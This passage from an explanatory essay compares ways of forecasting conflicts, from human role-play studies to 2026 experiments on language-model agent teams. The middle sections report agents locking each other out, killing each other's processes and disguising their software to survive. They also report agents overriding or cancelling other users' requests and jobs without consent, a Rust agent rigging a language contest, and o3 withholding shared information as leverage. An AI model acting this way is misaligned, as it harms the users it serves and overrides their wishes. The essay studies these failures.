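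Only 21 of the 558 people Green first contacted completed a questionnaire. Armstrong thinks this favoured game theory, because the keenest experts were the most likely to reply. He also removed the five interactive disputes one at a time to check whether any single dispute produced the result. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 69% for role-players and between 22% and 33% for game theorists.

Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had long promoted role-playing, and he and his colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the six disputes. He also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes replication by someone else more valuable. Green (2002) replied to his critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* and invited supporters of game theory to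 repeat the study.

Researchers compiled the lists of options after the disputes had ended, except those for the 55% Pay Plan and the Nurses Dispute. The participants did not know the outcomes, so their answers were still predictions. But a writer who knows how a dispute ended may include details that point towards the ending, even without noticing.

### Three more disputes

Some critics suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict, so Green added three cases that matched the kinds of dispute for which game theorists had published predictions. In Telco Takeover, one American telephone company tried to buy another in 2001. Personal Grievance was a disagreement between a New Zealand students' association and an employee over her pay grade. Water Dispute was a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria, whose dam on the Euphrates was reducing the flow into Iraq. Troops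 were gathering at the border, but Syria released more water.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Personal Grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water Dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of all eight | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The last row combines these disputes with the five earlier ones that involved interaction. Game theorists did better on the new cases, averaging 39%, but so did unaided students. The figures for single disputes are rough because only seven or eight game theorists predicted each new one. Seven random guesses at Telco Takeover would all be wrong 13% of the time. Simulated interaction's lead in all eight disputes is more persuasive evidence.

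These results would surprise most people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 30% for unaided novices, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists.

Forecasters can do even better by running several simulations and taking the most common result, which was right in seven of the eight disputes. The game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Pooling helps only if the individual forecasts tend towards the right answer, and the game theorists' forecasts barely did.

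Green also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, since a wrong forecast can still help someone prepare if it is close to what happened. On a scale from 0 to 10, simulated interaction scored 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the game theorists' wrong forecasts were mostly not close.

### Why acting out a dispute helps

*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested whether role-players forecast well simply because they consider the dispute from each party's point of view. People who thought carefully about each role without acting it out did little better than chance. Across nine disputes, 27 postgraduate students at a naval college were right 31% of the time and 103 second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Accuracy was 60% when groups of people took the roles and interacted.

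The interaction itself therefore appears to be what improves the forecasts. A union's response to an offer depends on how management made it, what the mediator has just proposed and how tired the parties are of arguing. One person forecasting alone would have to imagine a long chain of such responses, and an early mistake could make the later ones wrong. If this is right, a list of the members' objectives is a weak basis for predicting what they will do together, even for an expert.

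General experience of conflicts does not seem to make forecasts accurate. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that forecasts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, and those made with low confidence 41%.

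Experts forecast conflicts better when they use their experience systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list similar past disputes, rate how similar each was to the new one, and match each past outcome to one of the options given for the new dispute. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers rather than from the experts' overall impressions of the case. These forecasts were 46% accurate, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, although such people might be better forecasters in general.

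The software company could use analogies in the same way. If it had records of five earlier releases with a similar pair of scoring rules, it could begin its forecast with how those releases ended. This resembles a base rate, but it comes from the cases most like the new team instead of from all teams.

### Language models as role-players

Language models could play the parties far more cheaply than students can, but Green's disputes are now a poor test for them because a model may have seen his articles, which contain the answers, in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably work. The paper avoids the problem by using a conflict that took place after the models' training.

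Another option is to compare models with human role-players in new scenarios. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did this with six models and four simulations, including a US–China trade war and a dispute over Greenland. Students had played the same countries and organisations, choosing from the same lists of economic, security and political actions. The models' choices resembled the students' in the first rounds but diverged as the simulations went on. This is worrying for anyone hoping to copy Green's method, because players respond most to one another in the later rounds. But the students' choices were not the real outcome either, so the comparison does not show which group would have made better forecasts.

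*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar weakness in models that simulated people in business experiments. The models were more reliable in roles that required responding directly to payoffs than in roles that required interpreting other agents' signals. A model could also reproduce the human result for the wrong reason.

For some questions, forecasting directly may work better than simulating. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), specially trained models forecast prediction-market prices 24 hours ahead. Direct forecasts were more accurate than step-by-step simulations, even when the simulations included the actual trading. Green found the opposite. Both results may be right, since a market price combines the actions of many traders, while a few people settle a pay dispute by talking.

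Few simulations of this kind have a track record that would show whether they are accurate. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. In 15 of them, the only test was whether the results looked plausible. The executives at Contact Energy used the same test when they rejected a forecast that turned out to be correct.

### How well do payoffs predict cooperation?

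In laboratory games, experimenters set the payoffs and can repeat the same conflict with many people. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies, which had more than 3,500 participants in total. She compared risk (the loss from cooperating with a defector) with temptation (the gain from defecting against a cooperator). Risk best explained differences in cooperation between games that people played once, while temptation best explained them when people played a known number of rounds.

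*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports a different result for games played once. The experiment varied each incentive while holding the others constant. Temptation had the largest effect on cooperation, partly because people facing a high temptation expected their partners to cooperate less. Risk had no significant effect.

This disagreement affects forecasts for the two versions of the coder and reviewer's game, which have the same risk but differ in temptation, with the second having half as much. A forecaster who relied on risk would expect equal cooperation in both, while one who relied on temptation would expect more in the second. The experiment is probably the better guide, because games from different studies can differ in many ways besides their risk.

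Any index we choose will be a weak predictor of how a particular pair of players behaves. Stivers and colleagues' best index explained 7.57% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Suppose that people cooperate half the time overall, and that an index with this correlation divides the games into two equal groups. People would then cooperate about 64% of the time in one group and 36% in the other. A forecaster who knew only which group a game was in would predict who defects with an AUROC of 0.64, which is better than chance but well below the 0.79 in the software company's invented records.

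Payoffs also affect cooperation in games with a known last round, where backward induction predicts that no one will cooperate. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) analysed earlier experiments and found that the details of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at first. Forecasts based on backward induction would miss these differences.

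Cooperation can be an equilibrium when players do not know which round will be the last. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium, but most may still not do so. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do.

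The original game between the coder and the reviewer illustrates the difference. Suppose that after each release there is a fixed probability that the two agents will work together again. If the coder is sure that the reviewer will cooperate until the coder defects, and then defect forever, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when this probability is 0.5 or more. Now suppose the coder thinks the reviewer is equally likely to follow that rule or to defect from the start, and must choose between following the rule itself and always defecting. Following the rule is then at least as good only if the probability is 0.6 or more, which is 1 minus the K-index. At 0.55, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a coder with these doubts would do better to defect.

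## What happens when language-model agents are given competing goals?

Language-model agents with competing goals often do worse than a single agent that serves everyone, and they sometimes sabotage one another. In several experiments from 2026, a forecaster who knew only the goals could usually have predicted that somebody would lose out. Predicting how the team would fail, or how badly, would also have required knowing which model the agents ran on, what each agent could see and who had authority to decide between them. None of the researchers recorded forecasts for particular teams in advance, so we can only ask what a forecast based on the competing goals would have got right.

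### Three agents, one program and three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents' goals could not all be met. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on a Python program on a shared machine, and each had to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model tested.

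Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own software so that it would survive. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent wins by removing the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one refuse to take part any further.
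- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- **Not settled:** the agents reach none of these endings within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, the company blog hyrax.dev reports that 61% of runs (Sonnet 4.6) and 60% of runs (Opus 4.6) ended by force. Dozens of runs with these two models also remained unsettled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

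The goals were equally incompatible for every model, so the misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues would be 1 for every team and could not have distinguished between them. A forecaster who predicted from the older models that about 60% of runs would end by force would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5, for which the figure was at most 2%.

We can deduce from the instructions, without running anything, that at least two of the three users will not get the program they asked for. A truce between the agents does not change this, which is the problem behind the title of the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up their users' instructions. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably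 favour Rust. The contests stopped the fighting, but they settled the users' disagreement by a method that none of the users had chosen.

How bad a run was also depends on when we assess it. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and some runs that one agent had won by force became truces after the winner restored access. A forecast that one agent would lock out another at some point could therefore be right even if a forecast that the same run would end by force was wrong. If real customers were using the program, the temporary lockout might matter more to them than the eventual truce.

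Why the models differed is unclear. Anthropic suspects that the older ones failed to consider what the other agents wanted. A LessWrong post with the same title, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, leaves open whether the company trained its newer models to cooperate. The answer matters for forecasting because a habit learned from one kind of dispute may not carry over to another.

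Anthropic does not describe any comparison runs in which all three agents had the same target language. Agents that each believe they are working alone could overwrite one another's files and mistake this for hostility, even if all three had Rust as their target. The experiment therefore shows that agents with incompatible goals can turn to sabotage, but not how much of the sabotage the incompatibility caused.

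### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Most conflicts at work leave more room for compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users who share something scarce, such as a budget or a calendar, and who would often accept less than they asked for. They ran up to five models on 77 scenarios in four environments, and compared three arrangements:

- A **coordinator** is a single agent that receives every user's request and serves them all.
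- In a **silent team**, each user has a separate agent, and the agents cannot message one another.
- In a **peer-to-peer team**, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can exchange messages.

Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, make up the MAMUBench benchmark. The table gives average results for two Claude models, Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

| Environment | Measure of success | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team |
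|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients scheduled properly | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Personal assistants | Runs that honour a user's request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

A prediction that the teams would do worse would have been right in all four environments, but the gap ranged from 9 to 44 percentage points, and the teams failed in a different way in each.

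### A budget that runs out overnight

In the token-budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to look after a set of computing jobs overnight. The jobs share a budget of tokens, the units of text a language model produces, and the budget is too small for all of them. The score is the value of the jobs that finish, as a share of the highest value possible.

In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts a little over five hours, while most of the jobs need 15. If nobody cancels or pauses anything, the team uses up the budget and finishes almost nothing. Across all 25 scenarios, silent teams achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

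A forecaster could have predicted this waste from the conflict, since each agent serves its own user best if the others make the cuts. They might have imagined agents grabbing tokens from each other, however, and the budget runs out even if every agent does nothing. In larger teams, most of them did exactly that. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action during the night, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 82% and 25%. In 96% of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent attempted anything in the last third of the night. (The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason.)

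An idle agent may be protecting its user's jobs, or it may expect another agent to deal with the problem. In the four-user scenario, one user had told her agent that Friday would be fine, and another had told his to drop as many of his jobs as necessary. Their agents could have cut those jobs without going against anyone's wishes. Paliskara and colleagues think the results are consistent with no agent taking responsibility for the whole budget.

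Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A forecast of such interference would have been right for some models and wrong for others. It would also have predicted the total damage poorly, because runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because the cancellations released tokens that let other jobs finish. The user who lost a job would still call that a failure, so a forecast has to specify whose outcome it is about.

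Some teams were given a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change the jobs, and in the other it only gave advice. Both versions beat the leaderless Claude teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. That comparison is slightly unfair, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The improvement over leaderless teams is more informative, because the users wanted the same things as before, but the conflict between them did much less harm once one agent was responsible for deciding.

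### Requests that nobody had reason to refuse

In the personal-assistant environment, agents for 4, 8 or 16 users place a joint food order or book a trip. One user makes a particular request, and the run succeeds if the final order or booking meets it.

Some of these requests are generous. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease asks the team not to spend the shared budget on a certified gluten-free meal for him, because two plain side dishes will do and he wants the others to eat properly. Opus 5 teams made an average of 3.4 edits per run that went against his request, even though a forecaster looking for competing interests would see no reason for the other agents to resist. Across all scenarios, between 65% and 77% of team runs contained at least one such edit, depending on the model.

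Timing seems to explain much of the failure. An agent could place the order before reading a message about the request. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order, the request had gone to the ordering agent or came from that agent's own user. But only 47–67% of those runs had the request in the text the agent was working from when it placed the order. Teams honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in that text, and 19–36% of the time when it was not.

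When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with the platform refusing any order while the ordering agent had unread messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a designated lead place the order made almost no difference, with 47% of the Opus 5 runs and 29% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeding. House rules against changing other people's items without asking helped moderately, raising success in new runs from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Over 90% of the edits to other users' items that went against the request still came before the affected user's agent had sent any message.

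The two environments therefore needed different fixes. A forecaster who knew only that several users shared a limited budget would have had no reason to recommend a lead for one and a block on unread messages for the other.

### Conflict or missing information?

When we replace a coordinator with a team, we divide the information as well as the objectives, because each agent starts with only its own user's request. We therefore cannot attribute the whole gap between a team and a coordinator to conflict, and the clinic environment shows how misleading that would be. Comparisons of team structures often have the same problem.

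Paliskara and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which 17 to 52 people call a fully booked clinic during one morning, and each caller talks to a separate agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move somebody's routine appointment, and the run counts as a success for that patient only if the agent also rebooks the person it displaced. Each scenario has two versions. In the assembled version, each urgent patient gives all the facts that make the case urgent in a single call. In the scattered version, those facts arrive over two to five calls. For example, a man on a blood-thinning drug asks to postpone a routine test, and his daughter later tells another agent that he has just started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test that day.

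| Model | Assembled: coordinator, team | Gap | Scattered: coordinator, team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3%, 71.1% | 12.2 | 84.6%, 70.2% | 14.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7%, 85.2% | 3.5 | 59.6%, 44.8% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8%, 92.8% | 4.0 | 92.6%, 56.9% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9%, 89.6% | 0.3 | 70.2%, 44.9% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1%, 82.5% | 9.6 | 76.3%, 67.9% | 8.4 |

The conflict between the patients is the same in both versions, because they need the same appointments. For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap in the scattered version disappears when the facts are given together. Anyone who saw only the scattered results and blamed competing objectives for GPT-5.6-terra's 25-point gap would have been wrong about nearly all of it. For Opus 5 and Qwen, scattering the facts hardly changed the gap.

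The gap that remains in the assembled version doesn't measure the effect of conflict either, because the coordinator still receives every call, while each agent in the team starts with only one patient's call. Paliskara and colleagues also screened the scenarios during development so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. This ensured that the tasks were possible, but may have favoured the coordinator.

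Rivalry also makes a poor explanation for how Opus 5 failed. Its agents took routine appointments too rarely, whereas agents that cared only about their own patients would have taken them too readily. In the assembled version, they booked 75% of the patients they missed for a later day. Lack of information was not the main reason for failure in the scattered version either, since for 80% of the missed patients at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Messages did not help, perhaps because the shared calendar and patient notes already let agents see what the others were doing. In the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and peer-to-peer teams 69.5%.

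The most effective repair was a set of three instructions: don't send an urgent patient away with an alternative, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and book before ending the call. Success across both versions rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The instructions did not change which patient each agent served.

### Giving a team a common goal

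To isolate the effect of conflict, we would need separate agents with the same limited information but a single objective. None of the four environments has exactly this condition. The closest is in the merge queue, where four users each want a code change released before a deadline, and their agents share one or two machines for testing.

In one variant, each agent received a written charter with instructions to treat the four changes as one release and deliver the most valuable set. The charter did not appoint a leader or add any facts about the changes. In another variant, the agents instead learned the release manager's order of priority. The table shows results averaged over three scenarios.

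| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer team | 81% | 78% |
| Team with the charter | 84% | 80% |
| Team told the order of priority | 96% | 83% |
| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |

The charter closed about 3 of the 11 points between team and coordinator for Opus 5, and 2 of the 15 for Sonnet 5. These averages suggest that opposed objectives caused only a small part of the gap, but the charter had one large effect, on Opus 5 in the hardest scenario, which had a single testing machine. There it raised Opus 5 from 65% to 81%, slightly above the coordinator's 79%, while Sonnet 5 rose only from 55% to 58%.

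These figures could understate the effect of conflict for two reasons. Each agent still had a user asking for one particular change, so the charter competed with the original objectives instead of replacing them. The ordinary instructions also already directed every agent to land the highest-value set, so even the teams without the charter had part of a common goal. On the other hand, some of the improvement may come from the charter's advice to settle an order within fifteen minutes and to give up the testing machine if an agent's change was not ready. That would make the effect of conflict look too large.

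The order of priority helped Opus 5 more than the charter did. Sonnet 5 needed an added instruction to drop the last change in the order at once, which took it to 98% but lowered Opus 5 to 81%. These variants had only four or five runs per scenario. The order of priority is partly information and partly a decision about whose change matters most, so we cannot infer from its success whether the agents had lacked knowledge or agreement. They had clearly lacked one or the other, because for any two changes that the original teams released, the more valuable one came first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order.

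### Social dilemmas with and without help

Abstract games avoid some of these complications because every agent knows the payoffs and none has private notes from a user. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game where three agents decide whether to contribute to a common fund. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

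When the agents met once and had no help, the newer models almost always defected. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. A forecast based only on the conflict would therefore have predicted almost perfectly whether and how the newer models would fail. It would also have been right about the size of the loss, since the agents gained on average only 7% of what full cooperation would have added.

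Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent:

- **Repetition:** the same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round and can see a new partner's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
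- **Mediation:** agents can hand their choice to a mediator, which follows a published rule that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** agents can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents themselves wrote proposals and voted on which to use.

| Mechanism | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
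| Reputation, fuller version | 23% |
| Reputation, basic version | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Under each of these mechanisms, both full cooperation and defection by everyone can be Nash equilibria. Equilibrium analysis therefore could not have predicted that contracts would recover more than three times as much as the fuller reputation system. Tewolde and colleagues write that they were surprised by how much the mechanisms differed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lower chance of further rounds was associated with more cooperation, even though it should make a good reputation less valuable.

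Contracts helped but did not remove the underlying conflict, as in the experiment where Schmid and colleagues let learning agents pay each other. A forecaster would also have to know whether the models involved can use such a mechanism. The weaker models often could not, and GPT-4o recovered only 45% of the gain with contracts and 24% with mediation.

The mechanisms also change what a forecaster should expect over time. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population of users who gradually switch to whichever models score best. Without a mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell to 2% because users abandoned the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99–100%.

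### When agents agree to defect

*CoopEval* gave agents an objective and a set of rules. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also varied how the prompt described teamwork. One of its four tasks, DayTrader, is a social dilemma that lasts 30 rounds. An agent can invest privately, which reliably doubles its money, or put money into a group pot with a higher total return that everyone shares equally. Every few rounds the agents can discuss what to do. The highest earner in each round after the first also gets a bonus, which gives the agents another reason to compete.

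Half the agents received only a basic description of a character and the task. The others also received guidance from research on human teamwork, such as to keep track of what their teammates know and maintain a shared understanding. The table gives the percentage of investments that went into the group pot, first for the basic prompt and then for the one with guidance.

| Model | 3 agents | 3 agents, fewer messages | 9 agents |
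|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 61, 83 | 0, 5 | 0, 13 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0, 57 | 0, 83 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0, 83 | 0, 7 | 1, 64 |

A forecast of near-total defection would have been right in all but one case with the basic prompt. With the guidance, it would have been right for GPT-5.5 but badly wrong for Claude in groups of three and nine, even though the guidance didn't change the payoffs. It would also have been wrong about how much the Claude agents would end with. In groups of nine, they averaged 15,005 with the guidance and 3,252 with the basic prompt.

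We should not read much into any single number. In another *CollabSim* task, three agents vote on a candidate, and the reported accuracy is always 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, as it would be with one run per condition. If DayTrader had as few runs, some of the differences between its conditions could be chance. The large effect of the guidance on Claude appears in groups of three, six and nine, so it is more believable than the odd result that Qwen cooperated more when it could send fewer messages.

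Chen and colleagues also read the agents' messages and found that agents sometimes failed to cooperate even when they understood each other. In one run, agents confirmed to each other that they would all invest privately, because the guaranteed return was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". In the larger groups, the agents' descriptions of the situation became more alike, although many of them were agreeing to defect. Checking those messages for hostility or confusion would not have revealed that the team was losing most of the money it could have made.

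## How often do teams fail when their members want the same thing?

Teams often fail even when their members share an objective. Two large studies of such teams report failure rates of 49% overall and of 41% to 87% depending on the system. A forecast based only on conflicts between members would give all these teams the same low risk, so its AUROC within this group would be 0.5. It would miss failures such as poor communication, clashing conventions and too much agreement.

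### What goes wrong in ordinary agent teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known collection of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They gathered 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company with a CEO, a programmer and a tester. The agents in each team had different roles but worked on the same task. Six experts read about 150 of these traces closely, and the researchers drew up a list of 14 failure modes in three categories.

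| Category | Share of failures | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

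The three shares add up to 100%, so they describe how the recorded failures divide up, not how many runs contained each type.

Most of the "inter-agent misalignment" category is poor communication and loss of focus, though the name suggests a conflict of objectives and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists "conflicting objectives" among the category's contents. The largest failure mode in the category doesn't require a second agent. The two modes that most resemble rivalry, withholding information (0.85%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), together make up less than 3% of all failures. In one trace labelled as withholding, a supervisor agent and a phone agent shared the goal of logging in. The supervisor told the phone agent to use an email address. According to the phone agent's documentation, the username was a phone number, but the agent reported only that the login details were wrong.

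Cemri and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, between three experts who labelled 15 traces in batches of five and refined the definitions after each batch. Most labels in the full collection come from OpenAI's o1 language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77. In that test, about a sixth of the failures o1 reported were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of those the experts found. The small shares in the table are therefore rough.

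The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% come from benchmark tasks, such as maths problems and writing simple versions of chess or Sudoku, not from production use. Cemri and colleagues tested different systems on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the systems. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models would probably fail less often on the same tasks.

Some of the failures do seem to come from how the team worked, since changing its organisation helped. In ChatDev, an agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a conversation without the CEO's agreement. With the same model and objective, giving the CEO the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the finished program against the overall task raised it by 15.6%.

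These shares may not hold for teams whose members work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that in each system in the collection, the agents share a workspace and a central program directs them. Teams that span separate organisations have additional problems, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the skill it needs. Agents may also withhold information far more often when they have confidential data to protect.

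### Errors that successful teams make too

A failure mode helps predict failure only if it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 labels to agents carrying out investigations. Repeating steps, the most common failure mode in the original collection, would have been a poor warning sign here, because agents using Gemini 3 Flash did it in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking would have been a much better sign, since it occurred in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones.

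*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among agents that debate a question over several rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, but 91.2% of the 500 successful debates examined also contained at least one error.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
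| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Agents in failed debates agreed too early and didn't correct their mistakes, but they reasoned badly no more often than agents in successful debates. Part of the difference between failed and successful debates follows from how the categories are defined, since a team that gives a wrong answer has usually failed to correct a mistake. Early agreement is more informative because a team can also agree early on the right answer.

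Access to evidence mattered more than how the team was organised. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. A forecaster who knew the agents' tools could have predicted much of the drop in failures, but knowing their objectives would not have helped.

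### Help that costs nothing

Agents that are all told to cooperate may still fail to help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists which agents have which pieces. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. Only the agent that completes a task earns the $10,000 for it, but every agent is told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

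A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each finished task immediately completes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to distinguish unwillingness from inability. When the system makes all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents not sending what others need. When it answers all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents failing to ask for pieces or submit finished tasks. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

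| Model | Requests answered | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 60% | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 6% | 30% | 14% |

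(The first column can exceed 100% because some agents sent information that nobody had requested.)

The two versions of Gemini 2.5 had little trouble sharing, but Flash was bad at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3 was good at those steps but bad at sharing, and reached 95% when the system did the sharing but only 15% when the agents did. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39% of its private reasoning entries, and a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared almost tripled its output. This is strong evidence that o3 was unwilling to share, which would have surprised a forecaster who expected the agents to follow their instructions.

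The evidence is weaker for the two smaller OpenAI models that Yadav and colleagues also consider unwilling. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks. Its output fell to 17% when the system made requests on its behalf. Unwillingness to share alone would not easily explain this drop. Perhaps the automated requests overwhelmed the agents or changed how they understood the game. GPT-5-mini improved by 75% with the bonus but by 99% with three instructions to request, send and submit. Those instructions changed no payoffs, so some of its agents may not have worked out what cooperation required.

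More capable models were not reliably less cooperative, despite the paper's title. The correlation between general ability and output was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models.

Measuring the conflict between the agents' objectives would have given little warning of failure. If agents value the group's revenue, as instructed, their payoffs agree completely. If they value only their own revenue, the payoff correlation in a two-agent version is zero, because each agent's income depends only on whether the other helps. Every combination of helping and withholding is then a Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium analysis would not rule out any result from perfect sharing to none.

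### Conventions that nobody agreed on

Agents can also fail when they are willing to help but expect different things of each other. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with an independently developed partner with no chance to agree on a plan first. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using small games in which both players receive the same reward.

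In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or off, at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. Using the light earns the pair 10 points if both players attach the same meaning to it, but the rules don't specify whether "on" means cat or dog.

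If p is the probability that Bob interprets the signal correctly, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average. This is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 75%. Two strangers who choose meanings at random match half the time, so signalling would earn them nothing on average, and Alice should remove the wall instead.

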